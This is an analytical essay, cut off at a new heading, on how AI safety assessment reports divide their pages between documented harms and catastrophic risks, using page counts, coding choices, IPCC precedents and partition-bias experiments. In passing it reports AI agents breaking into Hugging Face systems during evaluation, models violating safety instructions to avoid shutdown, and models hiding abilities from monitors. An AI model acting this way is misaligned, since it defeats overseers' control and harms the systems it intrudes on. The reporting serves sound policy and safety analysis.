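# How AI risk assessments divide their space between documented harms and possible catastrophes

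## What AI risk assessments are and why their use of space is disputed

In an AI risk assessment report, a panel of experts summarises for governments the evidence on what AI systems can do and what harm may result. The two main series deal mostly with general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the language models behind ChatGPT. The experts set out what researchers know and do not know, and leave policy decisions to governments.

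Any such panel has to divide a limited number of pages among very different dangers. The risk chapter of the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), for example, is roughly fifty pages long. Criminals already use AI for fraud, and biased systems already contribute to discriminatory decisions. Economists disagree about how many jobs AI will destroy. An AI system might help someone without training to make a biological weapon, and future systems might escape human control altogether. The panel cannot look up how much each of these risks matters, because that is a large part of what governments want the panel to tell them. Some readers will also treat the number of pages each risk gets as a ranking.

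### The two report series

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the governments present agreed to support a shared scientific account of advanced AI. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, said in a government press release that she had commissioned Yoshua Bengio to produce it. Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired the series from the start. The interim edition, Bengio (2024), *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, came out in May 2024 with 75 contributing experts. The first full edition, Bengio (2025), *International AI Safety Report*, followed in January 2025 with 96, and the second in February 2026 with more than 100. Each edition came out before an international AI summit (Seoul, Paris, New Delhi), so its first readers were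 ministers and their officials. For the 2026 edition, the team narrowed the subject to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage.

More than thirty people wrote the 2026 edition, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to a group of senior researchers, to reviewers from civil society and industry, and to an Expert Advisory Panel whose members were nominated by more than thirty countries and international organisations. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, which build the systems under assessment. The writers take up comments "where appropriate" and have full discretion over the content, so the governments that nominate advisers cannot veto the draft. Bengio and colleagues describe the drafting and review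 but do not explain how the team settles the length of each section. Settling it was probably difficult, since the contributors to the 2024 and 2025 editions wrote that they continued to disagree on several points, "minor and major", about capabilities, risks and remedies.

The second, younger series comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up on 26 August 2025 through its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. The Panel's forty members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Every year the Panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive"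 summary report, and it may add shorter thematic briefs. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI. The members elected two co-chairs, Bengio again and Maria Ressa, an investigative journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The UN panel's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) appeared on 1 July. The Panel's members produced it in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than sixty times online. They describe it as a broad consensus that commits no member to every point. The Panel has not yet consulted outside experts widely, so the report has probably had much less outside review than the Safety Report. The Panel promised a first comprehensive report for 2027 in a press release (UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund gave money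 or help in kind. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, has since reported that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed AI companies it assesses.

The two series are less independent than their separate mandates suggest. Besides Bengio, at least four members of the UN Panel (Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf) wrote for or advised one or more editions of the Safety Report. Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat, sat on the Safety Report's advisory panel for the first two editions. The UN Panel also cites the 2026 Safety Report repeatedly and takes from it, among other points, the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting before the evidence is adequate and waiting until action may come too late. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker evidence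 than agreement between independent panels would be.

### The basic terms

Seven terms recur in any discussion of how such reports use their space.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Documented harm | A harm from AI that someone has recorded in the world, even if nobody knows its total extent | Criminals use AI-generated content in scams |
| Conjectural risk | A possible harm that people infer from argument, experiment or trend, and that nobody has yet recorded at the scale feared | A novice makes a biological weapon with an AI system's help |
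| Loss of control | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and people cannot readily regain it | An AI agent copies itself to computers its developer cannot reach, and nobody can shut it down |
| Space share | The fraction of a report's pages, words or summary items that one risk receives | Fraud gets five pages of fifty, a space share of 10% |
| Implicit weight | The importance that readers infer from space, order and wording when the writers give no explicit ranking | An official sees ten pages on cyberattacks and four on fraud, and concludes that the panel worries more about cyberattacks |
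| False balance | Presenting claims as equally supported when the evidence for them is unequal | A writer treats a large field study and a single thought experiment as equal grounds for concern |
| Uniform hedging | Using the same cautious wording for risks whose evidence differs in kind or strength | "AI could enable fraud" and "AI could escape control" stand side by side, although only the fraud has already happened |

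"Documented" and "conjectural" describe the state of the record. Neither word gives the odds, and a conjectural risk may be quite likely.

Even when a harm is documented, its frequency, severity or cause can remain uncertain. Bengio and colleagues say that AI-enabled scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery are well documented, but that systematic data on their prevalence and severity remain limited. In other cases, the event is certain but AI's role in it is not. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI links "documented deaths" in its executive summary to chatbots that reinforce users' existing beliefs, but later describes lawsuits that *allege* chatbots contributed to suicides. The courts have yet to decide how far the chatbots caused those deaths.

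Loss of control raises a different problem, because the two panels define it differently. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The UN Panel's first thematic brief defines it more broadly, as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The brief concerns an incident from the summer of 2026, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People halted the agents, so the incident does not meet the first definition. It arguably meets the second, since control that fails now and then is not reliable. If a panel devotes four pages to the incident, anyone counting pages has to decide whether to classify them as covering a documented harm, evidence for a conjectural risk, or both.

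### Why "speculative" is a disputed label

Critics often call the catastrophic risks speculative. The word can mean that nobody has seen the harm happen or that there is no good reason to expect it. When someone means only the first, others can easily think they mean the second.

It also lumps together claims with quite different support. Bengio and colleagues write that the evidence for risks from future capabilities consists of modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. A laboratory result in which an AI system violates its safety instructions to avoid being shut down is much more than a guess, although the behaviour it demonstrates falls far short of a catastrophe.

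The Hugging Face incident again shifted the boundary between documented and possible harms. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. In September, the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release for its thematic brief. In it, Bengio said that three conditions had now come together in a real system: a misaligned goal (one that differs from what people intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The Panel's default reading is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not take the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. The incident therefore supports part of the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe,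 while the rest of that argument is still inference.

Members of the Panel have argued publicly about vocabulary. The Straits Times, in *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, reported on an event in New York on 21 September 2026, shortly after a former Anthropic employee said that AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Joëlle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive and Panel member, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Bengio asked for a distinction between what scientists know and what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", and said that experts still disagree about the extrapolations. His phrase is more useful than "speculative" because it lets readers ask how plausible a given extrapolation is.

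### The two complaints

"The ethics side" is shorthand for people who put present harms and rights first. They argue that assessment reports give catastrophic risks more space than the evidence justifies. In their view, this coverage draws attention away from people whom AI systems already harm and gives scientific credibility to scenarios that nobody has observed.

The safety side, meaning people who put catastrophic risks first, complains that panels favour whatever is easiest to document and so leave too little room for dangers that could be far worse than any on record. On this view, readers then assume that a risk with little evidence behind it is small, and may discover their mistake too late to act.

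Many people belong to both sides or to neither, and the labels fit the UN Panel's co-chairs poorly. In July 2026, Ressa told Kawamori for *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* that information integrity was "the core of the battle", since people who cannot tell fact from fiction cannot have a democracy. Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. But Ressa also used the language of catastrophe. She called the damage that lies already do online "information Armageddon", and in the press release for the preliminary report she spoke of risks "to our species". At the September event she objected to treating the two concerns as a choice, saying that for a very long time people have talked about AI risk as though it were either existential or did not really matter.

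### Why the pages are hard to divide

Much of this dispute arises because different ways of ranking the risks put them in different orders, as the five risks from the opening example show.

Among the risks that these assessments cover, fraud has the strongest evidence, while loss of control, in the strict sense, has never happened. The evidence for discrimination is nearly as strong as that for fraud, and the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes it as growing. Findings on jobs conflict. American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI have seen relative employment declines of roughly 15%, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. There is even less evidence on biological weapons. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.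 The UN Panel lists non-State actors' use of biological and chemical technologies among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions.

Ordering risks by probability also puts current harms first, because they are certain. For risks further down the list, the evidence is not much of a guide. Thin evidence about biological weapons is compatible with either a high or a low probability, and experts who read the same studies disagree. In the interim Safety Report, Bengio listed large-scale job losses, AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control in a single sentence and noted that researchers debate how likely they are. He attributed much of the disagreement to different expectations about what society will do about the risks, which no study of today's AI systems can settle.

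Ranking the harms by the severity of a single event nearly reverses the list. A fraud hurts a person or a firm, while an engineered pandemic could kill millions and a true loss of control might be permanent. But fraud and discrimination across hundreds of millions of users could also add up to a very large total, and nobody can say how large because there are no good figures for how common they are. The order therefore depends on whether severity is measured by the worst case or by the total harm.

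The panels do not choose among these orders in their statements of purpose. The UN Panel promises a "balanced" analysis, by which it means one free of undue optimism or pessimism, but that does not help it choose between a page on fraud and a page on pandemics. It says it concentrates on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, but its executive summary contains no test for what counts as pressing. Bengio and colleagues come closer to a rule when they explain that governments initiated the Safety Report so that institutions could act in proportion to the severity and likelihood of the risks. They do not mention strength of evidence there, though a panel of scientists is better placed to judge that than severity or likelihood.

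## Counting the pages each risk receives

Neither panel publishes a ranking of risks by importance, but anyone can use the contents page of an assessment report to work out in a few minutes how much space each risk received. The counter has to make several decisions, though, and some of them affect the result more than the panel's own choices do.

### The procedure

Pages are the easiest unit to count because the table of contents lists page numbers, but a page may hold a chart or definitions instead of an argument. A word count leaves out the charts, but it requires the full text and a rule for where each subject starts and stops. Counting the items in a summary shows what the writers kept for people who read only the summary. Citation counts depend heavily on how much research exists on a subject, which the writers don't control.

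These units can give different results even over a few paragraphs. The evidence chapter of the preliminary report by the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has one lettered item headed "Loss of control" and two whose headings name biased AI or the right to non-discrimination. The item on loss of control has a little over 80 words, slightly more than the two on bias together, which have a little under 70. But the items on bias cite seven references, while the item on loss of control cites none.

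A researcher can also count across documents by using the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks drawn from published frameworks, to find how many frameworks include a given risk. That number would show how widely people agree that the risk belongs on a list, but not how much space it gets, since a risk can appear in nearly every framework and take up one line in each.

After choosing a unit, the counter sets the denominator, which might be the whole report or only its chapter on risks. The counter then codes the text by assigning each section to a risk, and writes down a rule for sections that concern several. The counter should then repeat the count with a second coding that a reasonable critic might prefer, and report both results. If they differ, the first result probably reflects the coding more than the panel's choices.

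### Three editions of the Safety Report

The Safety Report suits this method because each edition has a chapter on risks with roughly one section per risk. The counts below run from the start of one section to the start of the next. In the 2026 edition, for example, the section on loss of control starts on page 76 and the one on labour markets starts on page 84, so loss of control gets eight pages. All page counts and percentages here are calculated from the contents pages of Bengio (2024), Bengio (2025) and Bengio and colleagues (2026).

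| Subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake content and crime | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Manipulation and influence | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Cyberattacks | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Biological and chemical risks | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Reliability | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bias | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Loss of control | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Labour markets | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Global divide in AI | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Market concentration | 2, with environment | 5 | 0 |
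| Environment | see above | 11 | 0 |
| Privacy | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Copyright | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Human autonomy | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 22 | 87 | 51 |

In 2025, the part on systemic risks opens on page 110 with a short note on terminology. The labour section starts on the same page and runs for nine pages. In 2024, market concentration and the environment share pages 58 and 59, and the table counts them together. The biological entry for 2024 is a section on "dual use science", meaning research that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. A zero means that the subject has no section of its own, though it may come up elsewhere.

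The totals leave out five pages from 2024 on cross-cutting risk factors and eight pages from 2025 on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. These pages don't belong to any single risk.

By this count, loss of control takes up 3 of 22 pages in 2024 (14%), 10 of 87 in 2025 (11%) and 8 of 51 in 2026 (16%). Bias takes up 2 pages in 2024 and 8 in 2025, about 9% in both years, and none in 2026.

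A section's length doesn't necessarily show how serious the panel considered the risk. The environment section was the longest in 2025, at 11 pages (13%), just ahead of loss of control, but nothing in it suggests that the panel considered environmental damage the most serious risk from AI. Bengio opens the section by describing general-purpose AI as "a moderate but rapidly growing contributor" to global environmental impacts.

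Whole pages are also a coarse measure. Suppose a section starts somewhere on page *a* and the next starts somewhere on page *b*. The counter records *b* − *a* pages, but the true length can be almost a page more or less than that, depending on where on the page each heading falls. For loss of control, this gives the following ranges:

- In 2024, between 2 and 4 pages of 22, or 9% to 18%.
- In 2025, between 9 and 11 pages of 87, or 10% to 13%.
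- In 2026, between 7 and 9 pages of 51, or 14% to 18%.

The ranges for 2025 and 2026 do not overlap, so rounding does not explain the rise in loss of control's share between those two editions. The range for the 2024 interim report covers nearly all of the other two, so we can't tell from this evidence whether loss of control had a larger or smaller share then than it did later.

The section on loss of control rose from 11% to 16% of the chapter even though it lost two pages, a fifth of its length. Its share grew because the rest of the chapter shrank more. The team dropped four subjects when it narrowed the scope, and the global divide and market concentration no longer had their own sections. Together these six subjects had filled 38 of the 87 pages in 2025 (44%). The only new section, on human autonomy, took up seven pages.

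Two further calculations separate the change in scope from the change in attention. The first counts only the seven subjects that have a section in all three editions. Loss of control takes up 3 of their 14 pages (21%) in the first edition, 10 of 49 (20%) in the second and 8 of 44 (18%) in the third. The last drop is small enough to be rounding, so its share of these subjects probably stayed about level. The second calculation adds the six dropped subjects back to the 2026 chapter at their 2025 length. The chapter would then have 89 pages, with 9% of them on loss of control.

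The 2026 edition has less on loss of control than the 2025 edition, in a shorter chapter on fewer subjects, so the 16% is not evidence that the writers had more to say about it. A critic could still fairly complain that an official who reads only the 2026 edition gets a chapter in which loss of control has the longest section and bias has none. But that complaint is about which subjects the chapter covers, and cutting the section on loss of control would not address it.

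### How the coding decides the answer

People who argue about how reports divide their space usually want to know how much goes to "catastrophic" risks as a whole, not just to loss of control. No contents page has a section with that name, so whoever counts the pages has to decide which sections to include.

A narrow coding counts only loss of control and biological and chemical risks as possible catastrophes, because these are the two subjects people most often mean by mass death or permanent disaster. A wider coding adds cyberattacks, since an attack on power or water systems could kill many people, and manipulation, since on a large enough scale it could disable a democracy. The table gives both, first as a share of the whole chapter and then as a share of the seven subjects common to all three editions.

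| What counts as catastrophic | Share of | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control only | All subjects | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Plus biological and chemical risks | All subjects | 23% | 22% | 29% |
| Plus cyberattacks and manipulation | All subjects | 36% | 36% | 57% |
| Loss of control only | Seven common subjects | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Plus biological and chemical risks | Seven common subjects | 36% | 39% | 34% |
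| Plus cyberattacks and manipulation | Seven common subjects | 57% | 63% | 66% |

For 2026 alone, the share given to catastrophic risks ranges from 16% to 57% of the same 51 pages, depending on the counting method. Both figures are arithmetically correct, so a reader could cite the 57% to argue that catastrophic risks crowd out everything else, or the 16% to argue that the panel neglects them.

Whether catastrophic risks gained ground in 2026 also depends on which risks are counted and which pages they are divided by. As a share of the whole chapter, they rise from 2025 to 2026 under every coding. Among the common subjects, the narrow coding falls from 39% to 34%, because the biological section lost two pages along with loss of control, while the wide coding rises from 63% to 66%, because the section on manipulation gained two.

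The wide coding also counts cyberattacks and manipulation as catastrophic, although both are partly documented harms. Bengio and colleagues list growing evidence of real AI-assisted cyberattacks among the main developments since the previous edition. A page about attacks that criminals have already carried out would count towards "catastrophic" even though it describes nothing catastrophic. Splitting such sections paragraph by paragraph would be more careful, but it would take much longer and require more judgement. The narrow coding therefore seems the better default, as long as the coder also reports the wide one.

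The choice of denominator also affects the trend. Loss of control's share of the risk chapter dips in 2025, but its share of all pages from the introduction to the conclusion appears to rise slightly with each edition, from 3 of 68 in 2024 (4%) to 10 of 189 in 2025 (5%) and 8 of 132 in 2026 (6%). Adding back the cross-cutting pages of 2024 and the open-weight pages of 2025 also removes the dip, giving 11%, 11% and 16%. The 2024 numbers are too small to show which pattern is right.

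Deciding how to count pages on mitigation is harder than choosing the denominator. Each edition has a later chapter on managing risks, and parts of it plainly concern one risk more than others. In the 2024 edition, that chapter has three pages on technical approaches to fairness, and adding them to bias gives it five pages, more than the three for loss of control. But a coder who adds mitigation pages for bias has to add them for every risk. The same chapter has two pages on aligning AI systems with their developers' intentions, which is largely what preventing loss of control requires, and adding those brings loss of control to five pages as well.

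In 2025, the overlap is much larger. At the end of the section on loss of control, Bengio refers readers to four sections on risk management, which total 38 pages. They cover general matters such as training more trustworthy models and monitoring systems in use, so they also apply to fraud, bias and cyberattacks. A coder could assign all, some or none of the 38 pages to loss of control, and there is no obviously correct rule for dividing them. Leaving mitigation out, and telling readers so, is probably the least bad choice, although the page count then understates the attention given to any risk that a report covers mainly through its remedies.

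### Counting mentions in the UN report

The preliminary report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not allow this kind of count, because most of its seven domains, such as "Economic implications" and "Human rights, information & democracy", mix several risks with the benefits of AI. Loss of control falls under the domain on security, systems and the environment, which takes up three pages. Those pages also cover cyberattacks, synthetic media, energy and water use, electronic waste and the exposure of poorer countries, and a long box on the cyber capabilities of recent models fills much of the space.

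In section 3.4, the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists the prominent risks of misalignment as "bias, AI-initiated deception, sycophancy and loss of control of powerful AIs". (Sycophancy is the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them.) These four very different problems share one sentence, and loss of control and bias do not have separate bullet points, so page spans cannot be used to measure the space each receives.

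Another way to compare the two subjects is to count mentions. In the body of the report, excluding the references, the phrase "loss of control" occurs five times. "Bias" or "biased" occurs nine times, but three of those uses are not about AI systems. The Panel uses the word once about its own balance and twice about gaps in economic research. That leaves six mentions of bias in AI, nearly the same number as for loss of control.

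A slightly different search reverses the order. The Panel often writes about losing control without using the phrase "loss of control", as when it says that "reliable methods for retaining control" over highly autonomous systems are lacking. Including such wording, along with "controllable" and "controllability" where they refer to AI systems, brings the total for loss of control to thirteen. Including "discrimination" and related words brings bias to eleven. The choice of search terms matters most in the executive summary, which refers to loss of control without using the phrase.

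A simple tally also counts every mention equally, though some are much more substantial than others. Two of the five uses of "loss of control" appear alongside bias in nearly identical lists in section 3.4. Another heads a full paragraph on why current oversight methods cannot detect a model that hides its abilities.

A word search misses harms described in other terms. The Panel gives considerable space to AI systems that work badly in most of the world's languages, including a map of language coverage and a box on mistranslation. In Tigrinya, which is spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. Many researchers would call this a form of bias. If the person classifying passages agrees, bias receives far more space in the UN report than loss of control does, even if a search for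 the word "bias" suggests otherwise. For a report structured like this one, it is more defensible to conclude that the Panel covers both subjects briefly in scattered places and that neither clearly dominates.

### A precedent from climate science

Page and mention counts show how a panel divided its space, but not whether the division was reasonable. Climate researchers have tried to judge this by comparing the attention each level of global warming receives with its probability.

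Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (*Betting on the best case*, 2021) applied this idea to reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. They used text mining, an automated search, to count how often the reports mention each level of warming, and compared the counts with each level's estimated probability. Warming of 1.5 °C and 2 °C was substantially overrepresented. Warming of 3 °C and above received less coverage than its probability warranted, and they called it "severely neglected" despite its potentially catastrophic effects.

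A follow-up, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, 2022), found that the first four IPCC assessments gave roughly equal attention to temperatures above and below 2 °C. The fifth shifted towards lower temperatures, and in the sixth only 14% of temperature mentions were above 2 °C. Yet the International Energy Agency expected that current measures would not keep warming below 2.4 °C and that it could reach 2.8 °C, according to the University of Giessen's (2022) press release on the study.

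The main objection, raised by a critic in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Betting on the best case*, is that the search looked for degrees of warming and would miss scenarios that researchers refer to by name. The important one is RCP8.5, the highest of the standard emissions pathways, which implies about 4.3 °C of warming. According to the critic, almost the entire literature on climate impacts compares RCP8.5 with a low-emissions pathway, so a study could be entirely about extreme warming and add nothing to the count for 4 °C. If the objection is right, a search for scenario names would have found heavy coverage of the high temperatures that seemed neglected in the search for degrees.

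The same objection came up in the discussion of *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures*. The researchers' side replied that the paper's main finding is a shift in the IPCC's reports compared with earlier ones, and that the paper is not a call to focus on RCP8.5. This is a reasonable defence of the trend, provided that IPCC writers did not also change how often they use scenario names in place of degrees. It is a weaker defence of the claim that high warming is neglected, because that claim depends on how much coverage high warming receives at one time, and the search may have missed much of that coverage.

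The critic also disputed the probabilities, arguing that newer estimates of climate sensitivity (how strongly temperature responds to added carbon dioxide) have a narrower range than the one in the 2021 study. The researcher who replied accepted this but said the average had barely moved, so higher temperatures would still receive too little research.

Researchers can do the same counting for AI risks, but they can't make the same comparison. Levels of warming lie on a single scale, and climate scientists can use models to assign a probability to each. Fraud, discrimination and loss of control have no common scale, and researchers disagree widely about the probability of the worst outcomes. Any verdict on the Safety Report's balance would therefore depend on the assumed probability of catastrophe. The report could look badly skewed in one direction if that probability is 10%, and in the other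 if it is 0.1%.

The dispute over RCP8.5 applies directly here, because a search for "loss of control" will miss passages about misalignment, deception or models that recognise when they are being tested, just as a search for "4 °C" misses mentions of RCP8.5. Such a count therefore needs at least a second search with other terms.

### What a page count leaves out

Even a careful page count doesn't distinguish pages that stress a risk from pages that may argue it is small or uncertain. The ten pages on loss of control in 2025 include a good deal of doubt. Bengio writes there that the evidence is mixed on whether the main causes of misalignment will become easier or harder to fix. He adds that some of the best-known mathematical models in the field rest on the unrealistic assumption that an AI system is equally likely to generalise from its training in any possible way. He also notes that loss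 of control need not be catastrophic, since computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

Pages under a risk's heading can also describe benefits. In the nine pages on labour markets in the same edition, Bengio reports that AI tools made customer service agents 14% more productive on average, and that losing a job raises the risk of death in the following year by 50% to 100%. Both findings add to the share of space counted for labour market risks, although only the second is about harm.

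Some subjects need more pages because readers know less about them. Most officials understand what it means to lose a job, but few know how a machine could come to pursue a goal that nobody gave it, so Bengio has to explain this before he can assess how likely it is. He describes an AI system whose developers rewarded it for picking up a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place during training, so the system learned to go to that place and ignored the coin when it appeared somewhere else. He then compares a system that behaves well only under observation to a dog that stays off the sofa while its owner is at home. These explanations take up space without implying that the risk is large, and a panel that wanted readers to understand each risk equally well would have to give some risks more pages than others.

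Format also distorts the page counts. Whatever their length, the 2025 sections on individual risks typically open with a list of key points and a box of definitions. This material takes up about one of the four pages on the global divide in AI research. The five pages on market concentration include two charts, one on the cost of training models and one on the market for cloud computing. Because a common template makes section lengths more similar, a page count probably understates how much the treatment of the longest and shortest subjects differs.

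A page count also doesn't show where a section appears. All three editions begin the chapter on risks with malicious use, continue with malfunctions and end with systemic risks. Fake content therefore comes first every time, and loss of control comes after bias in the two editions that cover both. This order follows the reports' classification of causes, and nothing suggests that it was meant as a ranking. Still, an official who stops halfway through the 2025 chapter will have read the full sections on fraud and biological weapons, and may never reach the eleven pages on the environment.

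## What readers infer from the space a risk is given

An uneven division of pages matters only if it changes what readers think or do. A long section on loss of control could make an official judge the event more likely. It could also make the risk seem more important without changing that estimate, or take up attention the official would otherwise give to fraud and discrimination. Researchers have run experiments relevant to each of these effects, though with car repairs, hospital patients and news headlines rather than assessment reports.

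### Missing and divided branches

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) reports the oldest relevant experiment. The researchers showed college students and garage mechanics a fault tree for a car that won't start. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts everything that could go wrong with a system into branches. One version had seven main branches, including battery charge, the ignition system and vandalism, with a last branch for all other problems. Participants imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and estimated how many belonged under each branch. Other participants did the same with three branches removed.

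Cars still fail from the causes left off the shorter tree, so people who saw it should have moved all of those cases to "all other problems". They moved only some, and the mechanics made the same mistake as the students. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) later tested three possible explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure what "all other" covers, or trust whoever drew the tree to have listed the main causes. Trust would probably matter a great deal with an assessment report, since officials have good grounds to believe an expert panel. If the panel leaves out a risk, they may assume it is small, even if the introduction gives a different reason for the omission.

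Fischhoff and colleagues also varied how much the tree contained about each cause. Adding detail to a branch changed people's estimates only slightly, but splitting one branch into two made that group of causes seem more important. If readers of reports behave the same way, the number of headings a risk gets may influence them more than the number of pages, so a page count would measure the weaker influence. The comparison is loose, though, because extra detail on a diagram means a few more labels, while in a report it can mean several pages of argument.

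### Why naming a possibility makes it seem likelier

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general explanation. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description *A* has some support *s*(*A*), roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that *A* is true rather than *B* is then

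*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

Suppose an official wonders whether the next AI disaster will come from misuse or from loss of control, and each description has a support of 10. The official gives each a probability of 50%. The panel then replaces "misuse" with fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and biological weapons, which brings more examples to mind and raises the support for misuse to 15. Misuse now gets 15/25, or 60%, and loss of control drops to 40%, although the official has learned nothing new about either. Tversky and Koehler call this change of description "unpacking". A panel could produce the opposite shift by unpacking loss of control into several possible routes.

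Doctors, who estimate probabilities as part of their work, show the effect clearly. For *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 junior hospital doctors at Stanford and told them she had only one condition. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

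| Possibility | Average with short list | Average with long list |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy | 50% | 69% |
| Gastroenteritis | 31% | 16% |

The group given the long list judged gastroenteritis about half as likely as the other group did, because the long list named other diseases separately. A documented harm could also seem less likely if a panel divided the other risks into many named ones but kept that harm as a single entry.

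In a second experiment, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man who had had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: death in hospital, survival for less than a year, survival for one to ten years, or survival for more than ten. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. Each group overestimated the likelihood of its outcome compared with the published figures. Assessment panels often give each section to specialists in that subject, so each specialist could similarly overstate, slightly, the one risk they were asked to consider.

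The effect can also change decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 148 medical students whether they would order a head scan for a woman with a fever and a headache. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% would order one, compared with 32% when it also named four more serious conditions. Both versions said that many diagnoses were possible.

Unpacking a risk does not always make it seem more likely, however. In later experiments, people judged an event less likely when the researchers spelled it out with unlikely or untypical examples. A section that illustrates loss of control only with exotic scenarios might therefore make it seem less likely than a one-line description would.

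A more charitable explanation is that the doctors assumed nobody would ask about a disease unless it was a serious possibility. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that this may contribute to the effect but doubt that it explains all of it. They asked 149 medical students to estimate either the probability that the heart attack patient would survive his stay in hospital or the probability that he would die during it. The averages were 78% for survival and 21% for death, which add up to 99%. If merely asking about an outcome made people raise their estimate of its probability, the total should have been well above 100%.

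When an assessment report names a risk, readers may be reasonable to raise their estimate of its likelihood, because a panel usually has some reason for including it. But they are mistaken to treat the report's headings as evidence of likelihood when those headings follow a classification of causes or a standard template.

### The pull towards equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005) argue in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* that people asked to assign probabilities to a list of events start by giving each an equal share, then adjust too little for what they know. They start from 25% each if the list has four categories and 10% if it has ten, so their estimates depend on how someone else divided the list. Across five studies, Fox and Clemen found this bias for both separate events and continuous quantities. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but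 leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

*Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Fox and Rottenstreich, 2003) reports a related experiment that changed only the wording of a question. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, which would each get 50% if split equally, while "Will the hottest day of the week be Sunday?" suggests seven, which would each get about 14%. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated most of that work with a much larger sample, 603 Americans recruited online.

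Ding and Feldman found the effect again for most questions, but it was usually smaller. The average estimate for Sunday was 32% with the first wording and 27% with the second. For a job candidate's chance of an offer, where the equal shares were 50% and 10%, the averages were 60% and 48%. They found no clear difference for a question about business or for a choice between a certain $10 and a chance of $50. In the original study, 23% of people took the gamble under the two-way wording and 11% under the other, but Ding and Feldman found 21% and 24%.

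Across Ding and Feldman's five probability questions, the average answer moved by between 4% and 47% of the change in the equal share, and by about a fifth on average. An official uninfluenced by any list might put the chance that loss of control causes the next AI disaster at 30%. If a report has one chapter on misuse and one on loss of control, the equal share is 50%, and moving a fifth of the way toward it would raise the official's estimate to 34%. If the panel instead splits misuse into four chapters and leaves loss of control as one, the equal share is 20% and the estimate falls to 28%. On these rough assumptions, the chapter plan changes the estimate by six percentage points, a real difference but a small one compared with the disagreement among experts about catastrophic risks.

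The calculation also depends on the question. The official was dividing 100% among rival causes of a single event. But most AI risks can occur together, as fraud and loss of control can, so their probabilities need not add up to any particular total. An official who asks "how likely is loss of control by 2035?" has no obvious set of shares to start from, so the pull may be much weaker.

### From likelihood to importance

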